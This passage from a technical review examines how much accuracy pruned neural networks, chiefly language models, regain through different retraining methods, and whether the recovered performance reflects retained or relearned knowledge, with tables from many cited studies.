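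### Is the permanent gap real?

The gap in this example comes from the constants $N_C$, $\alpha$ and $E$, which differ greatly between fits. Chen and colleagues fitted the law separately for two model families and two kinds of structured pruning, depth pruning (which removes layers) and width pruning (which makes every layer narrower). $R^2$ measures how well a formula fits. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and a negative value means the formula predicts worse than always guessing the average. The last column gives the value of the final bracket with unlimited text, calculated for the largest model in each family.

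| Fit | $N_C$ | $\alpha$ | $E$ | $D_C$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | $R^2$ | Bracket, unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, depth | 0.02 | −1.57 | 0.14 | 5.94 | 0.23 | −1.08 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3, width | 0.05 | −1.68 | −2.52 | 5.86 | 0.08 | −0.97 | 0.38 | −1.30 | −0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, depth | 0.01 | −3.73 | 0.20 | 4.32 | 0.21 | −1.17 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
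| Qwen-2.5, width | −0.58 | 0.38 | −1.89 | 7.01 | 0.10 | −1.28 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −2.3 |

For depth pruning the bracket stays positive, so some damage is permanent. For width pruning it is negative, which would mean that a narrower model retrained on enough text ends up better than its parent. The Llama width fit is poor enough to dismiss, but the Qwen width fit is the best in the table. It predicts that a width-pruned Qwen-2.5-3B would overtake its parent after very roughly 80 billion tokens, while the longest retraining run in the study used one billion.

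A pruned model could in principle beat its parent on the kind of text used for retraining, since the parent may have seen less of it. Chen and colleagues measured too short a range to tell whether this happens, because a curve that levels off above the parent's loss and one that eventually dips below it look almost the same over that range. The law is good evidence that more text helps less and less, but weak evidence about where the improvement ends.

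The range is narrow in other ways too. They pruned six models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, removed 15% to 35% of the weights, and retrained on 0.5 or 1 billion tokens. They also fitted a version for 2:4 sparsity, which leaves out $\rho$ and $L_0$ because that pattern always removes half the weights. They attribute the poor Llama fit for width pruning to the 8-billion-weight model, which did unusually badly. Its channels had similar importance scores, which may have made it hard to tell which ones to remove.

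Within this range, the law predicted the losses at the highest pruning rate with an $R^2$ of about 0.97 when fitted at the two lower rates. It did much worse when fitted to small models and applied to a larger one, with an $R^2$ of −0.54 for Llama and −0.88 for Qwen under depth pruning. The predicted loss curves still flattened at about the right point, which is useful for deciding when to stop retraining, but the predicted loss values were wrong.

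The negative $\alpha$ may be part of the reason, because it makes the permanent damage from depth pruning grow with the size of the parent. When a third of the layers are removed from a parent with 70 billion weights, the Llama constants give a perplexity about four times the parent's, even with unlimited text.

### When layers go, accuracy drops suddenly

A real model of that size did far better. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers from seven language models, including Llama-2-70B. Each layer in such a model adds something to the signal it receives and passes on the sum. If the signal barely changes across a run of layers, those layers add little, and the model may work without them. The researchers therefore measured the angle between the signals at different depths, removed the run of layers across which the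 signal changed least, and connected the layers on either side. Then they "healed" the model by training small added components on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

They tested the models on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy after healing stayed nearly flat as they removed layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing:

| Model family | Share of layers removed when accuracy fell to chance |
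|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

Healing (fine-tuning after pruning) only slightly increased the share of layers that could be removed before accuracy collapsed. It had a much larger effect on the loss. Before healing, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where accuracy collapsed. After healing, it rose slowly and steadily, even through that collapse. For Llama-2-70B, this continued until at least 80% of the layers were removed.

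A retrained model can predict ordinary text almost as well as the original model and still do no better than guessing on an exam. Gromov and colleagues leave open why retraining removes the sudden jump in loss but not the sudden drop in accuracy. Part of the explanation may be that loss, like perplexity, averages over every word, and few words in web text depend on the facts that an exam asks about. The P2 law predicts only loss, so accuracy could collapse suddenly even where the law predicts a smooth curve.

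How much can be removed before performance drops also depends on the test. Removing any layers at all lowered Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description.

Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, this damaged the model far more than choosing layers by angle, but after healing the two methods performed about equally well. The researchers take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join between layers and doesn't teach the model anything new. The small amount of text used for healing fits that view, though two models might also score similarly because both learned from the same text.

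### Mathematics and code models

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, measured recovery on the kind of task that suffered first in Llama-2-70B. They used four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised in mathematics and two in writing code, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights each. They removed between 5% and 35% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks and left the attention parts alone, so they removed a smaller share of all the weights. They chose to remove neurons that were more active on general questions and conversation than on the model's own speciality.

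Each model then trained for two passes over about 7,000 examples of its own task. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved before and after this retraining. The mathematics test is GSM8K, and the code test is HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
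| 5% | 93.3 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 82.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 47.6 → 48.8 |
| 15% | 89.2 → 90.3 | 76.5 → 78.7 | 74.4 → 82.9 | 38.4 → 51.2 |
| 25% | 82.9 → 86.1 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 59.8 → 78.0 | 22.0 → 43.3 |
| 35% | 57.9 → 73.8 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

Without retraining, scores fall faster once more than 15–20% of the neurons are removed. Retraining slows the decline but never fully restores the unpruned model's score. The small code model's score drops from the start, losing 14 points at the first pruning step even after retraining.

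Siam and colleagues report the largest relative gains at the heaviest pruning, but a large relative gain can still leave a model far below its parent. At 35% pruning, fine-tuning raised the small code model's score from 6.7 to 31.1, which was still only half of the parent's. The share of lost points recovered is a better measure, and even within this one study it didn't consistently rise or fall as pruning got heavier. The 7B mathematics model recovered 21% of a small loss at 15% pruning and 44% of a large loss at 35%, while the 7B code model's share fell from 78% to 59%.

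Small differences in the code columns mean little, because each problem is worth 0.6 points and the researchers ran the test once. For example, after retraining, the small code model solved only four more problems with 15% of its neurons removed than with 5%.

Pruning also damaged the models' ability to stop generating text. With 30% of its neurons removed, the 7B mathematics model fell into endless repetition on 99.7% of problems, but it still solved 69% of them because it often gave the right answer before repeating itself. Retraining evidently restored the ability to stop much more easily than the ability to answer correctly. It cut the mathematics model's repetition rate to 23% and the small code model's rate at 35% pruning from 92% to 1.5%, but the code model still failed two-thirds of the programming tasks.

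Which neurons were removed mattered more than how many. When Siam and colleagues removed the neurons most specific to the task, without retraining, the models failed completely once around 10% were removed. A recovery curve therefore depends as much on the pruning method as on the model.

### Models that see and read

Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) pruned further and retrained on more data in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*. A vision-language model answers questions about images. It has an image encoder, a language model, and a small projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The team pruned only the language model, which holds most of the weights, then trained it to give the right answers and to match the parent's internal signals.

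The table gives average scores on nine tests as a percentage of the parent model's. Pruning removed whole layers at 15% and 30%, and attention heads and neurons at 45% and 60%, because those choices worked better after retraining.

| Language-model weights removed | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Bunny-v1.0-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 72.2 → 98.1 | 88.8 → 99.0 |
| 30% | 69.2 → 96.4 | 69.0 → 94.4 |
| 45% | 32.4 → 84.0 | 47.4 → 90.5 |
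| 60% | 6.8 → 78.1 | 14.5 → 83.9 |

Huang and colleagues call pruning up to 30% a safe zone and 45% the tipping point. They report similar averages for a third model, Mini-InternVL-Chat-4B, which retraining raised from 57.4% to 96.0% at 30% pruning and from 40.5% to 86.2% at 45%. Those figures need some caution because, at each pruning ratio, all nine of that model's retrained scores are the same percentage of the parent's, to within 0.2 points. Nine separately measured tests would hardly ever agree so closely.

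The average makes the recovery at 60% look better than it was. On POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is in the picture, the pruned LLaVA scored 3.9 before retraining. Guessing would score about 50, so the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Retraining brought it to 84.1, close to the parent's 87.0. On MMMU, a harder multiple-choice exam, retraining raised the score from 23.3 to 27.7, compared with 35.1 for the parent. The retrained model therefore reached 79% of the parent's score, but it recovered only 37% of the points lost to pruning, because the pruned model already scored 23.3, probably by guessing.

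Huang and colleagues also tried training only the projector, which holds less than 1% of the weights. With 15% of the language model removed, this brought all three models above 95% of their parents' scores. With 60% removed, it brought them to between 60% and 80% of those scores. A part that small can't have supplied much of what the language model had lost, so most of the recovered score must have come from abilities that the remaining weights still had, or from guesses that now counted because they were in the right form.

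Retraining also needed more data as more weights were removed. With up to 45% of the weights removed, retraining on a twentieth of the data gave over 90% of the performance achieved with the full set, but at 60% the gap between partial and full data widened. Huang and colleagues conclude that as pruning increases, retraining shifts from realigning weights that still work to relearning what was lost. As with BERT, though, a need for more data is only weak evidence of relearning.

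## Does the method of retraining change how much comes back?

A recovery curve shows how much accuracy one retraining procedure restored. Another procedure may restore more in the same pruned network, sometimes only because it uses a higher learning rate. So when researchers report that fine-tuning couldn't restore a network's accuracy, the network may still have been able to recover further.

### Three ways to retrain the same network

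Training usually starts with a large learning rate and lowers it in stages. In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) trained a ResNet-56 for 182 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 91 epochs, 0.01 for the next 45 and 0.001 for the last 46.

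Suppose an engineer prunes this network and wants to retrain it for 136 epochs. Renda and colleagues compared three ways to do it:

| Procedure | Starting values of the surviving weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Final values (epoch 182) | 0.001 throughout |
| Weight rewinding | Values from epoch 46 | 0.1 for 45 epochs, 0.01 for 45, 0.001 for 46 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Final values (epoch 182) | Same as weight rewinding |

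All three retraining methods keep the deleted weights at zero. Weight rewinding, which came from research on small networks that train well on their own, discards the last 136 epochs of training and repeats them without the deleted weights. Learning-rate rewinding, which Renda and colleagues proposed, keeps the trained values of the remaining weights but retrains them with the larger learning rates from earlier in training.

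The comparison of fine-tuning, weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding used ResNet-56, two larger classifiers trained on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), and a translation network with 165 million weights. At low sparsity, all three procedures matched the unpruned network. At higher sparsity, fine-tuning lost the most accuracy, and learning-rate rewinding lost slightly less than weight rewinding. Both forms of rewinding beat fine-tuning whenever retraining lasted between 25% and 90% as long as the original training. *Reproducibility Study* (2021) independently reproduced the results for all three procedures.

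The schedule also affects how far a network can shrink. With learning-rate rewinding, Renda and colleagues removed 83% of the weights from the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 without losing accuracy. The resulting network needed 4.8 times fewer calculations than the original, whereas a similarly accurate one produced by fine-tuning needed only 1.7 times fewer. But rewinding required a lot of training, because they removed 20% of the remaining weights per round and repeated the full 90-epoch schedule each time. Reaching 83% took eight rounds and 810 epochs, including the original training.

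The remaining combination returns the weights to earlier values but keeps the learning rate small. It did slightly worse than fine-tuning and much worse than the best method. The large learning rate therefore accounts for most of the benefit, and the starting values matter much less.

### Why larger steps help

Le and Hua (2021), in *Network Pruning That Matters*, tested whether repeating the original learning-rate schedule has any special benefit. One alternative, a "cyclic" schedule, quickly raises the learning rate to the highest value used in the original training, then lowers it along a smooth curve. It usually did slightly better than learning-rate rewinding, so the benefit comes from the size of the steps. Le and Hua suggest that pruning leaves the network in a poor local minimum, a place where any small change increases the error, and that larger steps can move it out of there. Their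 results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

One of their experiments shows how misleading fine-tuning can be. They took networks that had already lost 40% of their filters (units that scan an image for a pattern) during training, and trained them further on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes:

| Network | Before retraining | Fine-tuning, 200 epochs | Cyclic schedule, 50 epochs |
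|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-110 | 68.4% | 69.0% | 70.2% |

The pruned ResNet-56 gained a full point in a quarter of the time when retrained with larger steps, which one might not have expected from the fine-tuning result alone.

Some of this improvement may come from better training in general rather than recovery. Le and Hua's lightly pruned ResNet-34 reached 73.4% on ImageNet with the cyclic schedule, slightly above the unpruned network's 73.3%. The unpruned network didn't get an extra cycle of training, which might have improved it too.

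Large steps also need time to pay off. On ImageNet, the cyclic schedule did worse than fine-tuning in short runs and overtook it only after about 45 epochs. Zimmer, Spiegel and Pokutta (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining*, explain this by treating retraining as training on a fixed budget. If the steps are too small, the network may never make up a large loss, but if they start too large, it may not have time to settle. They therefore set the starting rate according to both the damage and the time available. If $\eta_1$ is the original starting rate, retraining begins at $d\,\eta_1$ and falls in a straight line to zero, with

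$$d = \max\left(\frac{\|W - W^p\|_2}{\|W\|_2\,\sqrt{s}},\ \frac{T_{rt}}{T}\right)$$

Here $W$ and $W^p$ are the weights before and after pruning, $s$ is the fraction removed, and $T_{rt}$ and $T$ are the lengths of retraining and original training. In the toy layer from the start of this report, magnitude pruning removed half the weights, and the first term is 0.40. If retraining lasts a tenth as long as the original training, the second term is 0.1, so the learning rate starts at 40% of its original value.

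### Random pruning can beat careful pruning

If the schedule matters this much, a new pruning rule can look good just because the network was retrained on a better schedule. Le and Hua tested this by removing filters at random, keeping as many in each layer as a published method had kept. They then retrained with the cyclic schedule and compared the accuracy with the published result.

One published pruning method scores each filter by its estimated effect on the error. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this method reached 76.4% accuracy with 11.4% of the weights removed, compared with 75.9% for random removal. With 44.5% of the weights removed, it reached 74.5%, compared with 74.9% for random removal.

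The choice of weights to remove still matters. The random networks inherited a sensible number of filters for each layer, and they had the better retraining schedule. When both kinds of network were retrained identically, Le and Hua found that random pruning was less accurate than removing the filters with the smallest weights. Good retraining narrows the gap between pruning rules, much as refitting did for magnitude pruning and Wanda in language models. A comparison of two rules is therefore hard to interpret unless both networks were retrained the same way.

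### Removing weights in stages

Pruning in stages lets the remaining weights adjust after each removal and lets the engineer remeasure which weights matter. The two-input example, where the output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, shows why remeasuring is useful. Deleting both weights leaves an output of zero, so the squared error is the full variance of $x_1 + x_2$, which is 3.8. Adding scores taken in advance would give only 0.38, because deleting either weight and adjusting the other gives an error of 0.19.

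With pruning in stages, the first deletion raises the loss by 0.19, and the surviving weight grows to 1.9 during retraining. Its importance is $1.9^2 = 3.61$ when measured again, so a pruning rule would remove a different weight next.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models with a method named ETAPS. ETAPS removes weights in up to 32 stages, following Zhu and Gupta's cubic schedule. Between stages it trains a small selection of the surviving weights, which in LLaMA-2-7B amounts to about 1.2% of the original number of weights. During this training it also records the gradient for every surviving weight, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in that weight. It then scores each weight for the next removal by multiplying the weight's absolute value by the average size of its gradient.

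The researchers then switched off parts of the method. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for LLaMA-2-7B, whose unpruned perplexity is 5.47:

| Version | 50% sparsity | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights removed in one step, then training | 6.54 | 11.47 | 34.17 |
| Stages, but scored by magnitude only | 6.71 | 12.06 | 32.64 |
| Stages, but no training in between | 8.31 | 22.52 | 463.2 |
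| Full ETAPS | 6.66 | 10.99 | 20.98 |

At 50% sparsity, pruning in a single step works as well as pruning in stages, in line with Janusz and colleagues' finding that one-shot pruning is enough at low sparsity. At 90%, the single step is much worse, even with the same amount of training. Stages alone don't explain the difference, because removing weights by magnitude in stages was barely better than removing them all at once. ETAPS leaves most surviving weights at their original values, so recomputing their magnitudes at each stage adds little information, whereas the gradients do change as the network shrinks. The same pattern appeared in two smaller models, although each result comes from a single run.

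Pruning in only four stages already gave a perplexity of 22.04 at 90% sparsity, so the stages don't have to be very small. The cubic schedule removes 52% of the weights in the first stage and at most 56% of the remaining weights in each later stage.

How the model reached its final mask also mattered more than how many weights were trained. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 90% sparsity in one step with Wanda, perplexity rose to 6,477. Fine-tuning every surviving weight on the same amount of text as ETAPS used brought it down to 31.27, while ETAPS reached 20.98 and trained far fewer weights.

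### Better is not the same as recovered

The main competing method to ETAPS at high sparsity is ELSA, which Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Unseen Frontier*. Earlier methods for language models mostly failed beyond 50–60% sparsity. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the goal of matching the parent's output layer by layer, since a good sparse network might work differently inside. ELSA instead minimizes the whole model's loss directly. It keeps two copies of the weights, one trained on text and one constrained to have the required number of zeros, and repeatedly pulls them towards each other until they match.

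Randrianantenaina and colleagues compared the two methods at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% sparsity. ETAPS had the lower perplexity every time. The table gives three of the five levels, with ELSA first and ETAPS second in each pair:

| Model | Parent | 50% sparsity | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.60 | 36.44 / 30.79 | 47.56 / 42.85 | 95.92 / 79.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | 14.61 | 19.55 / 14.84 | 25.32 / 20.26 | 60.96 / 54.64 |
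| Gemma-2-2B | 8.71 | 12.52 / 10.33 | 20.51 / 15.67 | 41.94 / 34.74 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 12.16 / 10.14 | 23.27 / 17.12 | 49.58 / 36.01 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 | 7.27 / 6.66 | 12.42 / 10.99 | 27.98 / 20.98 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.88 | 6.54 / 5.92 | 11.14 / 9.37 | 30.19 / 17.50 |

The largest improvement, 42% for LLaMA-2-13B at 90% sparsity, is the least certain because the ELSA figures for that model come from Lee and colleagues rather than a new run.

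ETAPS comes close to full recovery only at 50%, and only in some models. At that level, OPT-1.3B nearly returns to its parent's perplexity, while LLaMA-3.2-3B remains 30% above its own parent's. At 90%, perplexity is 2.9 to 4.6 times the parent's in all six models.

Accuracy recovers even less. LLaMA-2-7B averages 60.2% on seven tasks before pruning and 32.6% after Wanda removes 90% of its weights. ETAPS reaches 38.8% at the same sparsity, closing less than a quarter of the gap, even though its perplexity is about 300 times lower than Wanda's. On two of the seven tasks, the ETAPS model does about as well as guessing. Gromov and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between text prediction and exam scores.

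A network with a tenth of its weights might be able to do better than these results. ETAPS and ELSA each trained on about 67 million tokens, while Xu and colleagues retrained their pruned models on 50 billion, roughly 750 times as many.

### Learning from the parent

In ordinary retraining, a language model learns from the word that actually comes next in a text. In distillation it learns from a teacher, often the parent, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. A standard way to measure the mismatch is

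$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where $P(y)$ is the teacher's probability for word $y$ and $Q(y)$ is the pruned model's. It is zero only when the two agree completely. Muralidharan and colleagues at NVIDIA made their Minitron models this way in 2024, by pruning a language model with 15 billion weights and retraining the smaller versions to match its outputs.

The parent's probabilities contain more information than the text does. Suppose the training text includes "The capital of Portugal is beautiful". Ordinary retraining rewards the model for predicting "beautiful". But after "The capital of Portugal is", the parent may give "Lisbon" a probability of 60%, and a pruned model that learns to match that probability can learn the name of the capital from a text that never mentions it. Training on the parent's probabilities can therefore restore lost facts as well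 as help the pruned model use what it kept. This makes it harder to tell retained knowledge from relearned knowledge, because a fact's absence from the retraining text no longer shows that the model retained it.

In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a variant in which the pruned model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the unpruned parent. They call this self-distillation because the teacher, the unpruned parent, is an earlier version of the same model. They pruned Gemma-4-12B by 50% and retrained it separately on science questions and on tool use (choosing and calling outside software). For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on the datasets' own answers. MMLU is the broad exam from the layer-removal experiments.

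| Retraining | Science | Tool use | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned parent | 52.7 | 51.6 | 77.6 |
| Pruned, no retraining | 40.2 | 51.6 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning on science | 53.7 | – | 60.4 |
| Self-distillation on science | 46.6 | – | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuning on tool use | – | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| Self-distillation on tool use | – | 60.8 | 62.7 |

Fine-tuning brought the science score back above the parent's, but MMLU stayed 17 points below. The parent's general knowledge clearly hadn't returned, and the science data may have supplied much of the gain. The tool-use scores are an even clearer case of new learning, because pruning hadn't lowered that score in the first place. (The test has only 97 questions, so each is worth about one point.)

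Liu and colleagues also measured how similarly the parent and the pruned model represent the same text in their last hidden layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. During self-distillation on tool use, the similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.54 while the score rose by nine points. On science, the similarity barely changed. So the pruned model didn't improve by returning to the parent's way of representing text, though it could still have kept knowledge and learned to reach it differently.

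The best sign that the pruned model retained knowledge is its MMLU score after self-distillation on tool use. The score rose by 7.5 points, a third of the loss from pruning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same task lowered it slightly. Answers about tool use, even with the parent's probabilities attached, are unlikely to contain many of the facts in an exam as broad as MMLU. The pruned model therefore probably still had much of the knowledge behind the gain, although some of the gain could come from choosing answers in the right format.

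## Is recovered performance old knowledge or knowledge taught again?

Four tests can help tell retained knowledge from relearned knowledge. One is to test the model on knowledge that its retraining data didn't contain, as with Liu and colleagues' MMLU scores.

| Test | Sign that the network kept the knowledge | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask differently and leave the weights alone | The answer comes back | The new prompt contains the answer, or repeated guesses hit on it |
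| Retrain only a tiny part of the network | The score comes back | The tiny part learned something itself |
| Retrain on data without the tested facts | The facts come back | The data implies them, or a teacher supplies them |
| Compare relearning speed with a network that never knew the facts | The pruned network is faster | It kept general skills that speed up any learning |

Failing a test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

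### Asking again

Evaluators usually have a language model pick its most probable next word at every step. If pruning moves the right answer from most probable to third most probable, the model gets the question wrong, but the right answer may still appear among several answers sampled at random from the model.

Wen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B at 50% sparsity. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's most probable answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among ten randomly sampled answers fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Lucky guessing doesn't fully explain this, because ten samples corrected 31% of the pruned model's errors but only 20% of the unpruned model's. Putting one worked example in the prompt also helped, cutting the gap between the two models on Swahili questions from 23.5 points to 5.5.

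These results are weaker evidence about stored facts than they seem, because every prompt included a passage to answer from. When the pruned model picked the right date for the discovery of the Azores, it may have found the date in the passage. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), pruning 30–40% of the weights already hurt models' recall of facts from training, but the models could still find answers in a supplied text after much heavier pruning.

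School mathematics problems don't include such a passage. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed 4 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. The table gives the percentage solved. MATH-500 is a harder test than GSM8K.

| Test | Pruned, 1 attempt | Pruned, 64 attempts | Unpruned, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
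| MATH-500 | 17.7 | 58.6 | 89.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 2.7 | 20.1 | 75.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning makes correct answers less likely but doesn't erase them. That is plausible for school mathematics but much less convincing for code, where the pruned model failed four-fifths of the tasks even with 64 attempts at each, compared with one for the unpruned model.

### Training a prompt instead of the model

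Hoang and colleagues tested whether pruning displaces a model's knowledge or makes the model forget it. They reasoned that a different prompt would be enough to reach displaced knowledge, but that the model would have to learn forgotten knowledge again through new weights. They pruned LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT and compared two remedies.

The first remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a prompt, a string of 26 to 100 artificial tokens placed before every input. In Hoang and colleagues' version, the model has two trained prompts and uses whichever one receives more attention from the input. The second remedy, LoRA, adds small trained matrices to the model's weights. Each remedy was trained on about 41 million tokens of general text. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks.

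| | LLaMA-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned, no remedy | 57.23% | 51.74% |
| Best LoRA | 57.63% | 51.79% |
| Best single prompt | 57.50% | 52.18% |
| Choice of two prompts | 57.53% | 52.18% |

The prompts did about as well as LoRA with far fewer trained parameters, and Hoang and colleagues take this as strong support for displacement. But neither method helped much. Choosing between two prompts raised accuracy by 0.37 points on average. With gains this small, the methods' similar results don't show that the missing knowledge is intact.

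The averages also hide changes in both directions. In LLaMA-7B, the choice of two prompts gained 2.2 points on HellaSwag and lost 4.2 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, LoRA raised the score from 28.9% to 33.3%, while the best prompt reached only 30.9%. If the facts had merely been displaced, the prompt should have done as well. (In OPT-6.7B, prompts did slightly better than LoRA on the same test.)

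Most of the study's evidence concerns quantization, where the average gain was about one point. Hoang and colleagues also didn't train prompts for the uncompressed models, so some of the gain may come from prompts that would improve any model.

A deeper problem is that a gain from either remedy could fit both explanations. LoRA changes weights, but the change may only redirect knowledge that the model kept. A trained prompt can contain up to 400,000 adjustable numbers, enough to carry some information from the training text. Even a large gain from prompts would therefore not have proved that the model had kept the knowledge.

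### Repairing a ten-thousandth of the network

Huang and colleagues' retrained projector was too small to supply much of the recovered performance, and other repairs retrain even less. In *PERP*, Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) pruned language models by magnitude, froze almost all the remaining parameters, and retrained a tiny fraction for 1,000 steps on web text. One version trained only the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs. Another trained only the normalization parameters, which rescale and shift the signals between layers.

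They compared these with full retraining and with a version of LoRA that keeps the deleted weights at zero. The table gives average accuracy and, in brackets, the share of parameters (weights and other trained numbers) that they retrained. OPT-30B was too large for them to retrain fully on one chip.

| Retrained part | OPT-2.7B, 50% sparsity | OPT-2.7B, 70% | OPT-30B, 50% | OPT-30B, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
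| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.4% | 36.4% | 31.9% |
| Normalization | 44.7% (0.013%) | 38.3% | 51.9% (0.005%) | 45.1% |
| Biases | 45.3% (0.034%) | 39.5% | 51.6% (0.013%) | 46.3% |
| LoRA with mask | 45.9% (0.88%) | 41.6% | 53.1% (0.33%) | 47.8% |
| Everything | 45.4% (100%) | 42.4% | – | – |
| Unpruned parent | 47.8% | 47.8% | 55.1% | 55.1% |

In OPT-30B at 50% sparsity, training about 1.5 million of the 30 billion parameters recovered 83% of the accuracy lost to pruning. In OPT-2.7B at the same sparsity, pruning raised perplexity from 12.5 to 265. Retraining only the normalization parameters lowered it to 17.2, compared with 15.6 for full retraining.

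Zimmer and colleagues also retrained the unpruned model on the same web text, a comparison that Hoang and colleagues lacked. They found no benefit, so extra training doesn't explain the gains.

Like Feng and colleagues' fixed vectors, a bias can't by itself supply a particular date, but it can bring a signal back into the range that later layers need. This probably explains most of the recovery, and it is consistent with the ten-line correction in *The Agentic Researcher*, which also worked by restoring the size of each layer's outputs. Retraining only the first or only the last part of the model barely helped, which suggests the damage was spread through the layers between them.

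One reason for caution is earlier work, cited by Zimmer and colleagues, in which networks with random, frozen weights reached significant accuracy after researchers trained only their normalization parameters. A random network has no knowledge to keep, so a tiny repair must be able to teach a network something new. Measuring how much would require applying the same repair to a random language model and comparing the results.

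Retraining only a few parameters also falls behind full retraining as sparsity rises. In OPT-2.7B at 70% sparsity, retraining the biases recovered 46% of the lost accuracy, while retraining all the parameters recovered 65%. The extra 19 points could be relearned knowledge, or they could equally be knowledge that survived pruning but needed more than the constant shift biases provide to become usable.

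### Removing a concept and watching it return

The retraining data in these experiments was general text, which may have contained the material tested. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), the retraining data did contain that material.

Lo and colleagues trained three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, for three epochs each to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Then they ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models on the same task. The table shows how F1 changed, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed names and false alarms.

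| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 |
| Retrained for 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 |
| Retrained for 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 |

After retraining, the concept of place names returned but was distributed differently across the layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's sixth and last layer held 22% of the neurons most strongly tied to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining it held 9%, and the fourth layer held the most, with 20%. In DistilGPT2 the peak moved from the sixth layer to the fifth, and in GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers.

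The neurons that took over had often responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese". So the network may have relearned place names by building on related knowledge it had kept. Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is loose.

None of this shows that the concept itself survived. The training data contains about 7,000 labelled place names, more than enough to teach it again. The recovery was not remarkably fast either, since it took two epochs and the models had originally needed only three to learn the task.

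The DistilGPT2 results are even harder to interpret as recovery of old knowledge. Deleting a random half of the model's neurons lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219. Deleting the neurons tied to place names did much less damage, so they can't have been very important to the model. After eight epochs of retraining, its score was well above the original, so the model must have learned something new.

### Relearning faster than a newcomer

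A person who relearns a forgotten list of words faster than someone new to it must have kept some trace of it. This idea comes from nineteenth-century psychology, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes the same faster relearning in neural networks.

Zimmer and colleagues observe that retraining a pruned network lowers its loss in far fewer steps than a new network would need for a similar improvement. This is weak evidence that the pruned network kept specific facts, because a network that starts from random values also has to learn grammar and everything else. It would be slower even if the pruned network had lost every fact being tested. A fair comparison needs a network with the same general skills that was never trained on those facts, and researchers seldom have one.

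Deeb and Roger (2024) make this objection to relearning speed in general in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They argue that, without a reliable baseline, the number of training steps a model needs to relearn a fact can't show whether the fact was hidden or gone, and they propose a different experiment.

### Practising some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger studied unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. They first define exactly what it means to remove a fact. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if

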